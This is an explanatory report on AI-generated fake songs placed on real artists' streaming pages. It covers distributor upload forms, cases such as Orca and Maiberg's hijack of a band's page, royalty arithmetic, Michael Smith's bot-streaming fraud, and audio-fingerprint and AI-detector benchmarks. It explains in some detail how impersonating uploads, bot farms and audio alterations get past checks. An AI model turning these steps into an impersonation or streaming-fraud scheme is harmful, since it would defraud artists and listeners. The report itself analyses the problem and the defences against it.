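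None of these experiments tested fans with a fake new song by a singer they follow, which would be the closest match to Sony's complaint. The researchers had also asked participants to look for AI. On a streaming service, Dunn's name beside a song implies that it is real, so listeners there will probably catch fewer fakes than the participants did.

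## How does a fake song reach a real artist's page?

A fake song usually reaches a real artist's page because someone tells a distributor that the page is theirs, and the distributor accepts the claim without checking it. The uploader needs an audio file, a cover image and an account with a distributor, but doesn't have to break into the artist's account.

### From the upload form to the page

*Why Is It So Easy to Flood Streaming With AI Slop?*, an article on the music site Hearing Things, describes each step of the process. Its writer went through almost all of them on DistroKid, which cost $3.75 a month. The writer had just interviewed John Ross, whose band Wild Pink had found a stranger's dance track called "Vibe Check" on its streaming pages.

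The writer uploaded the recording of that interview and chose Wild Pink as the artist. DistroKid showed Ross's photo and the title of his latest album, and the writer confirmed that this was the right Wild Pink. The writer then ticked two boxes, one confirming that the writer had recorded the music and the other that the release didn't use anyone else's name without approval. The writer stopped before pressing the final button. By then the form had accepted the writer as songwriter and owner of the recording, so any royalties would have gone to the writer's bank account and not to Ross.

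Several artists can share a name, which is why DistroKid asked which Wild Pink was meant and why streaming services give each artist page its own ID. CD Baby's *I need help with my artist ID* tells customers to open the links to the possible pages and confirm which one is theirs. EmuBands' *Spotify Artist Profile Protection* describes a similar form, in which customers search for their name and select a page, or leave the field blank to get a new one. Ben would select Dunn's page. The distributor puts the chosen ID in the song's metadata, and according to The Playground's *Spotify's Biggest Artist Impersonation Problem?*, that ID determines where Spotify displays the song.

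A release that arrives without an artist ID can still end up on a real artist's page, because the service then has to match it by name. iMusician's *Why your release ends up under the wrong artist profile* warns that an algorithm may assume a newcomer's song belongs to an established artist with the same name. LANDR's *How do I ensure that my release will be under the correct profile* tells customers to copy the capital letters in the name exactly, since the matching is case-sensitive.

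The distributor then sends the release to every service the customer has selected. DistroKid often delivers to Spotify within a few minutes, and Spotify typically takes another two to five days to process it, according to Berklee Online's *Use Spotify and DistroKid Tools to Boost Streams*. On release day, "Late Trains" would appear under Dunn's photograph, beside her real albums. Spotify might also recommend it to her listeners in Release Radar, a personalised playlist of new music.

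Strangers' songs were reaching real artists' pages before today's song generators existed. Input's *Spotify is letting scammers rip artists off in plain sight* reconstructed how one such song reached the page of TV Girl, a band with more than a million monthly listeners. Someone had probably submitted it under the band's name to the distributor La Cupola Music, perhaps along with a dozen songs under other popular names. La Cupola then used TV Girl's existing ID instead of creating a new one. AI has since made it much quicker to produce songs for this purpose.

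### Who could check, and who usually doesn't

The distributor has the first opportunity to catch an impersonator, when a customer opens an account or claims an artist page. Companies such as DistroKid and TuneCore often pass songs on without any authentication, according to Michigan Public's *Your favorite band has a new single?* (2025), a republished NPR report. Chow (2026), in *AI Slop Is Flooding Streaming*, found that many distributors lack robust ways to stop people impersonating existing artists. Customers can lie when they tick the boxes on DistroKid's form, although their false answers may help the company close their accounts later.

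If the distributor asked for Ben's passport, it could confirm his identity but not whether he may release music for Carla Dunn. Many honest customers upload music under a name that isn't in their passport, including managers, small labels and the band member who handles the paperwork. A real artist who has just changed distributors also looks much like an impostor, since both are new customers claiming an established page.

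A better check would involve someone who already controls the page. A distributor could, for example, send a code to the page's registered manager and hold the release until the person uploading the song entered it. In AFP's *'Easiest scam in the world'* (2025), the Australian musician Paul Bender, who found four AI songs on the pages of his band The Sweet Enoughs in 2025, complained that streaming had not kept up with security measures such as two-factor authentication.

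The streaming service has the next chance to catch a fake song, during the days it spends processing the release. The Playground reports that Spotify generally relies on the distributor's metadata. Spotify is now testing a tool that lets artists review releases before they appear, but if an artist doesn't respond, Spotify publishes the song on schedule by default.

After that, the job falls to the artist and the fans, who can only react to a song that is already public.

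### Orca, Water Spring Mountain and a jazz EP

In July 2025 a fan congratulated the British folk singer Emily Portman on her new album, but she hadn't released one since 2022. She found the album, *Orca*, on Spotify, Apple Music and several other services. The song titles resembled ones she might have written, but she told AFP that she "very quickly" recognised the music as AI-produced. Other people believed it was hers, despite what she called the "pristine perfection" of the vocals and their "vacuous lyrics".

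Portman believes someone trained an AI on her earlier albums. That is possible, but a general song generator given a good description of her style might have produced something similar. She never found out who was responsible. She and Bender each asked the services to remove the fakes from their pages. AFP reports that removal took between 24 hours and eight weeks, but doesn't say how long each artist waited.

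Here We Go Magic, an American indie rock band, had released nothing since 2015. Its singer, Luke Temple, woke one Monday in 2025 to Instagram messages about a new track that didn't sound like him. "Water Spring Mountain" was on Spotify, Tidal and YouTube, with what looked like an AI-made picture of a waterfall. It was a strummed acoustic song, unlike the band's music, which has synthesizers and swirling guitars. When NPR asked, Spotify said it would soon remove the track from the band's page, and Tidal confirmed it had taken the track down. YouTube didn't reply. NPR's report doesn't give the date the song first appeared, so how long it stayed up is unknown.

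In the third case, a listener wrote to the jazz critic Ted Gioia on 28 February 2026 about an EP that Spotify had just recommended, supposedly by the pianist Benny Green and the late singer Freddy Cole. Gioia asked Green, who confirmed it was fake and said his manager was trying to get it taken down. The next day, Green asked his fans to help him reach Spotify. The EP was still streaming a week later, according to Gioia's account in The Honest Broker, *Is Spotify Enabling Massive Impersonation of Famous Jazz Musicians?*

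More fakes turned up while Gioia was looking into this one. Spotify recommended a "new" track by the trumpeter Nat Adderley to a drummer who had been teaching one of Adderley's tunes. The recording had no trumpet on it, and the artwork showed a musician with three hands. The listener who had found the Green EP then counted nine fakes among the 65 tracks (14%) in his Release Radar. One jazz fan's playlist is little evidence of what most people receive, but it does show that Spotify was promoting the fakes as well as storing them.

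Listeners flagged the songs in all three cases. The distributors had accepted them, and the services had published them under the wrong names, either without noticing or without acting until someone complained.

### A reporter's test in September 2026

On 10 September 2026 the song "Riding High" appeared on the verified Spotify page of Lathe of Heaven, a punk band from Brooklyn. The reporter Emanuel Maiberg had made it with a simple prompt to Udio and released it as theirs without the band's knowledge. He also got it onto the band's pages on Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music. He published the results a week later in *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music* (Maiberg, 2026) on the technology news site 404 Media, and other outlets picked up the story.

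His test took the final step that Hearing Things had stopped short of. It shows that a stranger could get a song past a distributor and four separate services. The song didn't need to be convincing. Maiberg wrote that any fan would immediately have noticed the unfamiliar singer and the unusual artwork. Spotify had verified the page, but evidently not each new song on it.

A single successful attempt can't show how often such uploads fail, but there is other evidence that people are using the method widely. Since July 2026, a group called Odette Child has logged more than 300 AI songs released as the work of stars, other celebrities or dead jazz musicians, according to Begeek's *Spotify piégé par de faux morceaux IA sur de vraies pages d’artistes* (2026). That count includes only the songs this one group happened to find. Begeek also says that about 50,000 AI songs reach Spotify every day,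 but Deezer published the same figure about its own service in November 2025.

### Quiet pages and famous ones

Dormant bands make good targets because they may not be watching their pages. Temple thought impostors could repeat the trick on many such bands and "collect some pennies hoping nobody will notice". According to Begeek, Spotify acknowledges that pages without active management are especially vulnerable. A band that has been silent for ten years may also have fans eager to click on anything new.

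Someone else has to complain on behalf of a dead musician, and it isn't always clear who. The saxophonist Sonny Criss died in 1977, but in August 2026 two new singles under his name were on Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube. The covers showed anime girls, and the credits listed "Zainul Irpan" as composer. Wilkins (2026), in *Spotify and YouTube Profiles of Legendary Jazz Musicians Hijacked*, found similar singles on the pages of the singer Jean Carne, the cornetist Red Nichols and the clarinettist Jimmie Noone, all credited to the same publisher. He wrote that without the covers, Criss's fakes would be hard to tell from his real work. Gioia suspects that impostors chose jazz because its musicians have complicated discographies that few listeners know well.

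Lesser-known musicians have a different problem. The British singer Ormella, who has 83,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, released a live EP in January 2026. A few days later someone added an AI song to her page, and Spotify notified her keenest fans. The song got a thousand plays on its first day. She told Chow that she has enough of an audience to attract listeners, "but not enough of a profile that my accounts are really protected". She also found the same recording on another songwriter's page under a different title. The same AI song can evidently be used on many artists' pages, as long as fans play it before they know what it sounds like.

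A star like Harry Styles has a label that searches for fakes and millions of fans who would notice an odd song on his page. That probably gets fakes removed sooner, but it doesn't stop them from appearing. Odette Child's list includes fakes of Taylor Swift, and Maiberg wrote on Bluesky that the method works even on her.

Stars are most exposed to fakes around a new release, when many people are searching for songs they haven't heard yet. Someone can exploit that interest quickly, as happened to Benedict Cork, a less famous singer. In late February 2026 he posted part of an unfinished song on TikTok, where it got more than 100,000 plays. Within days, someone had used AI to add instruments, backing vocals, a second verse and a bridge, one line of which Cork wished he had written. The complete version appeared on streaming services under the name Eduardo Arguelles rather than Cork's, and Cork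 got it removed after a few days. If the uploader had credited it to Cork, fans waiting for the song would have had little reason to doubt it.

An impostor can also set up a separate page under a similar name. After the Australian band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard left Spotify in protest at its chief executive's investments, an act called King Lizard Wizard appeared there with AI versions of the band's songs, with the original titles and lyrics. Spotify's Release Radar recommended one of them to a listener, who posted about it on Reddit, according to Engadget's *An AI copycat of King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard went unnoticed*. Checking who controls the band's page wouldn't have caught the copycat, which used a different page.

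### Direct uploads to YouTube, TikTok and SoundCloud

YouTube, TikTok and SoundCloud let people post music directly, without a distributor. Ben could upload "Late Trains" to any of them in a few minutes. It would appear on his own channel, so he would have to deceive listeners with the title, the picture and perhaps a channel name like "Carla Dunn Official". The fake Taylor Swift release of March 2026 seems to have been this kind of upload.

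These platforms also accept releases from distributors. YouTube collects these recordings on automatically created "Topic" pages, where Wilkins found the Sonny Criss singles. A picture of one of the anime girls had replaced Criss's photograph. A fake on YouTube may therefore be on a stranger's channel or on a page that appears to belong to the artist.

How a fake song was uploaded also affects its removal. A distributor can withdraw a song from every service at once, but deleting a direct upload removes only one copy from one platform, and the same user may have posted others elsewhere. Sony hasn't disclosed how many of its 260,000 requests were for songs on its artists' official pages and how many were for direct uploads.

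### The distributors' side

The distributor RouteNote argues that easy access to streaming services benefits independent artists, but concedes that it also lets people deliberately upload fakes under popular names. Strict checks would be hardest on customers with the least paperwork, such as a teenager releasing a first single.

The volume of uploads is also large. Deezer alone was receiving about 170,000 tracks a day in April 2026. Checking each one for a minute would take more than 2,800 hours a day, or about 350 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a lot of staff for companies that charge a few dollars a month, though not impossible for a whole industry. Distributors could also greatly reduce the work by checking only new customers who claim an existing artist's page. Volume therefore helps explain why nobody listens to every song, but it is a weaker explanation for why a stranger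 can choose Wild Pink's page unchallenged.

Charley Kiefer, who works for the distribution arm of Here We Go Magic's former label, told NPR that the problem of fake songs on real artists' pages would probably grow unless both the "plug and play distributors" and the streaming services dealt with it.

DistroKid has recently become stricter about AI, which has hurt some of its honest customers. Gouveia (2026), in *The AI Purge Has Begun*, complained that the industry's crackdown was also deleting songs by human musicians because the software couldn't distinguish them from AI songs. He wrote that more than 30% of artists use DistroKid, so even a small error rate could affect many people. AI detection also can't replace identity checks, because it would let through a human soundalike.

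### Honest mistakes

Some songs reach the wrong page by accident. If two bands are called Wild Pink, the second may choose the first one's page on the form, or a service may combine them because the names match. Distributors call this a mapping error. AWAL's *My release is on the wrong Spotify artist page* says it is common and affects all distributors. An honest mistake and a deliberate fake can look identical in the metadata, since both attach a recording to someone else's artist ID. A distributor that banned every customer who made this mistake would punish many innocent musicians.

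Impersonated artists often have to use a process designed for mix-ups. The Playground reports that Spotify frequently tells artists to contact the distributor that delivered the song, which may respond slowly or misunderstand the complaint. KEXP's *AI-Generated Music Is Siphoning Streams from Artists in Seattle and Beyond* (2024) reports that a member of the group Joy Wants Eternity wrote to Spotify about a fake album, got no answer, and turned to his own distributor, CD Baby. Storm Surge of Reverb's *The Great AI Surf Scam* describes how the Italian surf band The Bradipos IV found a fake album called *Surf Tides* on its page and asked its Facebook followers for suggestions. Hypebot's *Music on the wrong Spotify artist profile* says that even a simple correction has no reliable timetable, because the change has to pass through several systems.

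The usual remedy for a mix-up may also be wrong for a fake. AWAL offers to move a misplaced song to the correct page, or to a new page if the artist doesn't have one yet. That works when the song is by a second band called Wild Pink. But if Spotify did the same with the fake "Late Trains", the song would leave Carla Dunn's page and stay online under a new artist, also called Carla Dunn.

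## Who earns money from a fake, and who loses it?

The person who uploads a fake collects its royalties, and the money comes out of what other recordings would have earned. The real singer bears most of the loss if fans play the fake instead of the singer's own songs, but if bots play it, the loss is spread thinly across everyone with music on the service.

### Dividing the royalty pool

Services usually divide the royalty pool in proportion to plays, as the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), an indictment for streaming fraud, explains. For a single track:

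payment = pool × plays of the track ÷ all plays on the service

A separate pool for songwriters works in much the same way, so Ben could also collect money as the writer of "Late Trains".

Suppose a small service has a recordings pool of $1 million for a month in which its customers play 200 million tracks. Each play is then worth half a cent. Carla Dunn's real songs get 2 million plays, or 1% of the total, and earn $10,000.

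Now suppose Ben's fake had also been on her page that month and got a million plays. Dunn's loss depends on what those plays replaced:

| What the million plays replaced | The fake earns | Dunn loses | Everyone else loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4,975 | $50 | $4,925 |
| Dunn's real songs | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Other artists' songs | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

Plays by bots belong in the first row, because a bot doesn't stop anyone from listening to something else. The total rises to 201 million plays, the fake takes 1/201 of the pool, and every other recording loses about 0.5% of its income. A musician who would have earned $20 that month loses 10 cents. The effect is the same when a fan plays the fake once out of curiosity and still listens to everything else they would have played.

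The second row is closest to Sony's complaint. Real fans would probably produce a mixture of these outcomes. If half of the fake's plays replaced Dunn's songs and half replaced other people's, she would lose $2,500.

Dunn's label would share her loss, since it receives the royalties first and pays her a portion. Some artists haven't yet earned back the advance their label paid them, and Hodge (2026), in *Music matters*, describes them as "unrecouped". When these artists lose royalties, they take longer to clear that debt.

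The service pays out $1 million in every case, and it may gain slightly from bots if their operator pays for their subscriptions. It therefore has little direct financial reason to stop fake plays, although angry labels and customers may give it other reasons.

### How much a fake might earn

Sony says the creators of the voice-cloned tracks are earning money from them, The Daily Aus reports. Many probably earn very little. The fake on Ormella's page got a thousand plays on its first day, which would be worth $5 at half a cent each. At that rate, 750 plays a month would cover the $3.75 that DistroKid charged the Hearing Things writer. An uploader can therefore profit from a song that hardly anyone hears, and uploading many songs improves the odds.

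Since 2024, Spotify has paid no recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous twelve months. The money goes to other tracks instead. The rule hurts someone who uploads thousands of songs that get a few plays each, but a fake on a popular artist's page could reach 1,000 plays within a day.

In 2024, Spotify began charging labels and distributors a fee for each track with blatantly fake plays. Apple Music is raising its penalties for people who use bots, according to IBTimes UK's *First Music Streaming Fraud Case*. Apple says it withheld payment for two billion fraudulent plays in a year, Mixmag Asia reports. At half a cent each, those plays would have earned about $10 million.

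These penalties are for fake plays, and an impersonator may not have any. If Dunn's fans play "Late Trains" because they think she sang it, the listeners are real, so software that looks for bots is unlikely to flag them.

### Michael Smith's bots

On 19 March 2026, in the week of Sony's announcement, Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, pleaded guilty in New York to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

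According to the indictment, Smith bought thousands of email addresses and used them to open accounts on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music under invented names. He paid people to type in the details, and at times had as many as 10,000 active accounts. He usually chose family plans because they cost less per user. To make the payments look unrelated, he got debit cards from a company that supplied them for business employees, and claimed the invented people worked for him.

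He ran the accounts on rented cloud computers, with several playing music at once in separate browser tabs. Small programs kept the songs going, and private networks hid the fact that everything was under the control of one household. In October 2017 he emailed himself the expected income:

- 52 cloud accounts × 20 bots = 1,040 bots
- 1,040 bots × 636 songs a day = 661,440 plays a day
- 661,440 plays × half a cent = $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year

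On these figures, one bot earned about $95 a month, several times the price of a subscription. The operation later grew to 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). That month's daily average was about four times the daily rate in Smith's email.

His main difficulty was finding enough songs, because a huge number of plays for one track would attract attention. As he told a partner in 2019, "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down." His own catalogue was too small. He tried using a music publicist's catalogue and selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs.

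He solved this problem with AI in 2018, years before Suno existed. The head of an AI music company agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the revenue, whichever was greater. The supplier called the product "instant music".

If Smith divided a billion plays among 50,000 songs, each song would get 20,000. The indictment's figure of only "a couple" of plays per song, for a billion plays divided among tens of thousands of songs, is therefore far too low. But 20,000 plays is still few enough to look like a modest success, which is presumably why he spread them out.

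Smith's income is uncertain. In February 2024 he boasted of four billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or 0.3 cents a play. When the US Department of Justice charged him, it alleged that he had made more than $10 million. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Stereogum. The forfeiture figure is the most reliable because both sides accepted it.

Several companies had suspected Smith long before his arrest. A distributor warned him about one song in March 2018 and told him in October of that year that it planned to remove his releases. A streaming service accused him of fraud in March 2019. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects royalties for songwriters from US services, stopped paying him in the spring of 2023. Smith or his representatives denied everything each time, and he was still boasting about his royalties almost six years after the first warning.

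### A crime without a famous name

The indictment doesn't accuse Smith of impersonating any real artist. He used randomly generated names such as "Calm Baseball", "Calorie Event" and "Callous Humane", though one may have matched a real musician's name by chance. His conviction therefore shows that people in the United States can go to prison for using bots to collect royalties, but not whether they can go to prison for releasing a fake Harry Styles song.

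At sentencing, Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme hadn't really affected any artists or songwriters, and asked for no prison time. Prosecutors and industry groups rejected this argument, and Koeltl called the fraud "extremely serious". Prosecutors wanted a sentence closer to four years, according to Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*. The maximum was five, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*.

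The defence could make that argument because of the royalty formula. Spotify alone paid out more than $11 billion in 2025, according to Hodge. If Smith had taken all $8 million from Spotify that year, it would have been about 0.07% of those payments, and an artist who earned $10,000 would have lost about $7. He actually spread the fraud over several services and years, so most individual losses were even smaller. Across a very large number of musicians, they still added up to $8 million, but nobody who lost a few dollars this way would have noticed or sued.

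The US Copyright Office has since opened an inquiry into fake plays and stolen royalties (Houghton, 2026, *US Copyright Office Probes Music Streaming Fraud*).

A track under an invented name can also harm a particular artist. In 2024 a fan told the Philadelphia folk duo Makeshift Hammer about *Blue Road*, an album by an unknown act called Carey Dupont. The songs were the duo's own recordings, slightly sped up or slowed down, with slightly altered titles. "Banker and a Liar", for example, had become "Bankers and Liars". Owen Lyman-Schmidt, one of the duo, tells the story in *AI Bots Stole My Music* (2026). This is almost the reverse of impersonation, because someone put a false name on real music. The false name doesn't attract the duo's fans, so the plays would have to come from recommendations, chance or bots.

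### Are the fakes "demand-driven"?

Dennis Kooker said in London that the worst fakes appear while an artist is promoting music because impersonators who rely on real listeners need people to be looking for the artist. "The problem with deepfakes is they are demand-driven," he said, according to Music Week.

The BBC's report, which The Ghana Report republished, makes the stronger claim that the fakes deliberately target musicians who are promoting a new album. Kooker's remark about "the worst" is consistent with many lesser fakes appearing at other times.

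His reasoning makes sense. In the example above, a million plays are worth about $5,000 whatever the song, and they are easiest to get when fans are already searching for new music. But this applies only to fakes that rely on real listeners, because someone with a thousand bots can get the same number of plays at any time.

Apart from Kooker's statement, the evidence consists of individual cases, and only some of them support it. The unauthorised version of Benedict Cork's song came out within days of his popular TikTok clip, and the fake on Ormella's page appeared a few days after her EP. Both fit his description. But Emily Portman had released no album for about three years when *Orca* appeared, Here We Go Magic had released no new music for ten, and Sonny Criss had been dead for almost half a century.

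Sony's own examples don't all fit Kooker's claim either. Aristegui Noticias lists Michael Jackson, who died in 2009, among the artists in the October total. A label can promote a dead singer's old recordings, but the singer can't be "out there promoting" them. Kooker's claim probably describes fakes of active stars fairly well, but it doesn't explain the fakes on neglected pages. Fakers may choose those pages because nobody is watching them.

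Sony could test the claim by comparing the fakes' upload dates with its artists' release dates. Upload dates would be better than discovery dates, because a label presumably searches hardest when it has an expensive campaign to protect. Some bias would remain, because fakes uploaded between campaigns are more likely to go unnoticed.

### Where the big estimates come from

The most widely repeated estimate, which is unofficial, is that up to 10% of the content on streaming services is fraudulent. Neither the BBC nor Political Bytes (2026) says who made the estimate or how they calculated it.

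"Content" is also ambiguous here, since it could mean 10% of the songs or 10% of the plays. The difference matters because, under the royalty formula, even a million fraudulent songs would cost other musicians nothing if nobody played them.

A second estimate puts the losses at up to $2.2 billion a year. Aristegui Noticias attributes it to industry executives, again unnamed, and applies it to mass-produced songs that bots play for royalties. The figure may not be independent of the first, because it is ten per cent of the roughly $22.1 billion that IFPI says streaming earned in 2025.

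The match could be a coincidence, but someone seems to have multiplied streaming revenue by the unofficial 10% to get $2.2 billion. If so, the figure adds no new evidence. It also depends on fraudulent content attracting a proportionate share of plays and on the services paying for all of them. The services don't pay for every play, and Apple left two billion unpaid.

Smith boasted that he earned $12 million in about five years, or $2.4 million a year. Reaching $2.2 billion would take about 900 operations of that size. There may be that many in the world, including some much larger than his, but an anonymous estimate is weak support for such a large figure.

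Deezer's figure has a better basis because the company can examine plays on its own service. It found that up to 85% of plays of AI-generated music were fraudulent in 2025, the latest full year available. IBTimes UK reported this as "around" 85%, which makes a maximum sound like an average.

The 85% figure is the fraudulent share of plays only for tracks that Deezer classifies as fully AI-generated. If these tracks received 1% of all plays on the service, their fraudulent plays would make up 0.85% of the total. A few heavily played tracks could account for most of the fake plays, so the figure does not mean that 85% of AI songs are fraudulent. It also does not measure money lost, because Deezer can refuse to pay for plays it has identified as fraudulent.

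All three figures concern fraud in general. None shows how much money people make by impersonating singers.

### What the fakes cost Sony's artists

The BBC and Music Week gave no figure in March for the income Sony's artists had lost, and Aristegui Noticias gives none in its report on the October total. To calculate the loss, Sony would need to know how often people played each fake and whether the service paid for those plays. The services should have that information. Sony would also need to know what listeners would have played instead, which is much harder to establish.

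If the 260,000 requests each concerned a different song and the average song got 1,000 plays, the fakes would have earned about $1.3 million at half a cent a play. With an average of 100,000 plays, they would have earned $130 million. Only the larger amount would be significant for a company of Sony's size, and even that is only about 0.6% of the industry's streaming revenue for 2025. Sony would have lost less than the fakes earned if some listeners would otherwise have played other labels' music or nothing at all.

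Damage to an artist's relationship with fans may matter more than lost royalties. Kooker complained that the fakes detract from what an artist is trying to accomplish with fans, which is hard to measure in plays. A label spends money before a release so that people will hear a song with a particular sound on a particular day. If a fake comes out a week earlier, some fans may hear it first and decide they don't like the artist's new direction. Others may stop trusting new songs on the artist's page, or blame the singer for lyrics a machine wrote.

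A bad fake could cost an artist more in ticket sales than in royalties. Kirk Sigmon, a lawyer whom Hodge interviewed, thinks touring is arguably a more reliable source of profit for artists than the "small drip feed" of streaming revenue. At half a cent a play, a $50 ticket brings in as much as 10,000 plays. If a million different people who would otherwise have bought tickets each played a bad fake once, and it put one in a thousand of them off going, Dunn's tour would lose 1,000 ticket sales, or $50,000. She might lose $5,000 in royalties from the same million plays.

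That calculation is deliberately extreme, since most listeners never buy a ticket and many would play the song more than once. A fake could even help an artist by reminding people of her and sending them to her real albums. Sony's allegation that fakes damage campaigns is still plausible, particularly when a convincing fake appears in the week of a release. Sony could support this by showing that sales, plays or ticket orders fell after a fake appeared, compared with similar releases that had none.

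## How can a fake be recognised?

Recognising a deepfake song means determining whether AI made the audio and whether the recording passes for the work of a particular artist. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, as can be seen with an imaginary ballad, Ben's "Late Trains", supposedly sung by Carla Dunn.

| | Sounds like Carla Dunn | Doesn't sound like her |
|---|---|---|
| AI made the voice | "Late Trains" with a cloned vocal; a song Dunn made with an AI copy of her own voice | A generated song by a made-up band; "Late Trains" with any generated voice and Dunn's name on it |
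| A person sang it | Dunn's albums; a human soundalike | Almost all other vocal music |

Three of these four boxes contain both fakes that Sony would want to remove and music that nobody should remove. Sound alone also can't show whether Dunn agreed to a recording.

Listeners are little help in identifying AI-generated songs. In a 2025 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97% failed a blind test with two AI songs and one real one, according to Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). If failing meant misjudging at least one of the three songs, random guessing would have done better, with a failure rate of 87.5%.

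### Fingerprints find copies

An acoustic fingerprint identifies one particular recording. Fingerprinting programs commonly start with a spectrogram, the chart of frequencies over time that voice-conversion software also uses. The program keeps only the strongest points on the chart, such as the start of a loud piano note, then pairs neighbouring points and stores their two frequencies and the time between them. One pair could occur in thousands of songs, but hundreds of pairs with the same spacing almost certainly come from the same recording.

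The strongest points tend to survive noise and compression, so the method can work on poor audio. *Assessing AI-Generated Music Detection in Real-World Broadcast Monitoring* (López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to find known songs in an archive covering more than 4,200 television channels. The archive's sound was much worse than what viewers hear, and people often talked over the music. The researchers kept only the clips the system found, so the study doesn't show how many the system missed.

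Fingerprinting would miss "Late Trains" because no earlier recording of it exists. The strong points on its spectrogram depend on which notes Ben sang and when, so giving his voice Dunn's timbre doesn't make them match any of her songs. Fingerprinting would probably also miss a new performance of one of her hits in her cloned voice, since nobody sings a song twice with identical timing. If Ben had put his vocal over the original backing track, fingerprinting might have recognised the instruments.

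The method becomes more useful once somebody has found a fake. A service can store its fingerprint and block the same file when it arrives again, which would help with the repeat uploads Sony complains about. The fingerprint could also have linked the fake on Ormella's page to the identical recording on another songwriter's page. But Ben can generate a new version of a song in minutes, and each version needs its own fingerprint.

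### The traces a decoder leaves

An AI-music detector relies on features that recordings from a generator share, so it doesn't need an earlier copy of the song. Some of the most reliable features come from the decoder, the network that turns compressed music back into sound.

Decoders usually rebuild the sound in stages, and each stage multiplies the number of values. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) explains the trace this process leaves. Two of the six researchers work for Deezer.

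Imagine a stage that turns 4,000 values a second into 16,000. In effect, it inserts three zeros after each value and then blends neighbouring values to fill the gaps. The blending is slightly uneven, and the unevenness repeats 4,000 times a second. On a chart of the sound's frequencies, this produces small peaks at 0, 4,000 and 8,000 hertz (vibrations a second). In general:

number of peaks = k ÷ 2 + 1, rounded down

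The stage multiplies the number of values by k, and the gap between peaks equals the number of values entering the stage each second. Several stages in a row produce a more complicated pattern.

The peaks' positions depend on the decoder's design. In earlier experiments, Darius Afchar and colleagues at Deezer trained decoders of the same design on different music collections and found the peaks in the same places. Ben's choice of lyrics, genre or singer therefore wouldn't move them.

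Afchar's group used this to build a very small detector. It averages the strength of each frequency over time, which makes the peaks easier to find because the notes change while the peaks stay at the same frequencies. It then subtracts the smooth background and compares what remains with patterns learned from AI tracks. The group reported accuracy above 99%. A musician who disputes the result can also ask to see the peaks, which is harder with detectors that give only a score.

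Other detectors are neural networks that learn from thousands of labelled spectrograms without anyone specifying which features matter. Liu and colleagues found that one such network relied heavily on the overtones and "s" sounds in vocals, which generators often reproduce imperfectly.

### Tests on clean and altered music

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of flagged tracks that really are AI-made, with recall, the share of AI-made tracks that the detector flags:

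F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector can have a low F1 score even if it never flags a human track. A detector that flags 90 out of 100 AI tracks and ten human ones has 90% precision, 90% recall and an F1 of 0.90. If it flags only 20 of the AI tracks and no human ones, its precision rises to 100% but its recall falls to 20%, which lowers its F1 to 0.33.

Dugelay and colleagues published their detector in July 2026. They wanted it to work on altered audio, because people often process a recording before uploading it, sometimes for artistic reasons. Their main test used the first 30 seconds of each of 5,000 songs from version 5 of Suno and 5,000 human recordings. On unaltered audio, the new detector and Afchar's older one both scored 0.998.

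One common alteration moves the decoder's peaks. The older detector looks for them in fixed positions, and it scored 0.675 on altered songs even after training on similar ones. The new detector slides its learned pattern along the frequency chart to find the best fit. It scored 0.986 on Suno version 5 and 0.855 on altered songs from Udio.

These scores apply to one kind of alteration. On another, the new detector's F1 ranged from 0.28 to 0.71, depending on the generator. Its F1 was lowest on Suno version 5, where it caught only about one AI track in six, though nearly everything it flagged was AI-made. Dugelay and colleagues think a different threshold might help, because the detector still tended to score AI tracks higher than human ones. They didn't test several other common kinds of processing.

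Detectors also go out of date. One trained on older Suno and Udio songs scored 0.965 on Suno version 3.5 but 0.360 on version 5, and Suno has since released version 6. Dugelay and colleagues can retrain their detector in less than five minutes on an ordinary graphics card. But someone must first collect songs from the new generator, and fakes can get through in the meantime.

### Eleven detectors on one benchmark

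The MUSEBENCH benchmark of October 2026 covers more generators and detectors. Liu and colleagues collected 19,903 human recordings and about 179,000 tracks from ten generators. They made most of the AI tracks from written descriptions of the human ones, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising differences in genre. They trained nine detectors on part of the collection and tested them on the rest. They also sent a smaller sample to two commercial services.

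The nine detectors then processed 8,672 recordings from a different archive. These were uploaded before 2010, long before modern music generators existed, so any recording flagged as AI-generated was a false alarm. The table shows results for five of the eleven detectors on ten-second clips.

| Detector | AI tracks missed | Human tracks wrongly flagged | Pre-2010 tracks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
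| Deezer's published method, retrained | 2.8% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| AST, a neural network | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| ResNet18, a neural network | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| Ircam Amplify, commercial | 28.9% | 9.0% | not tested |
| Resemble AI, commercial | 35.3% | 70.8% | not tested |

ResNet18 was nearly perfect on the main test but flagged almost three-quarters of the older human recordings as fake. It may have learned incidental differences between the two halves of its training collection, such as file quality. López-Ayala and colleagues cite research showing that detectors can rely on such differences.

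ResNet18 also missed less than 1% of tracks from any generator that Liu and colleagues left out of its training. A network that treats unfamiliar music as AI would get the same result, so this is not necessarily a strength.

Deezer's published method, Afchar's detector, raised the fewest false alarms on the pre-2010 recordings but missed many tracks from some generators it hadn't been trained on. When a single generator was left out of its training, it missed 2% of that generator's tracks for Suno, 61% for Udio and 97% for Google's Lyria. Even when it was trained on every generator, one kind of alteration raised its miss rate from 2.8% to 93.6%.

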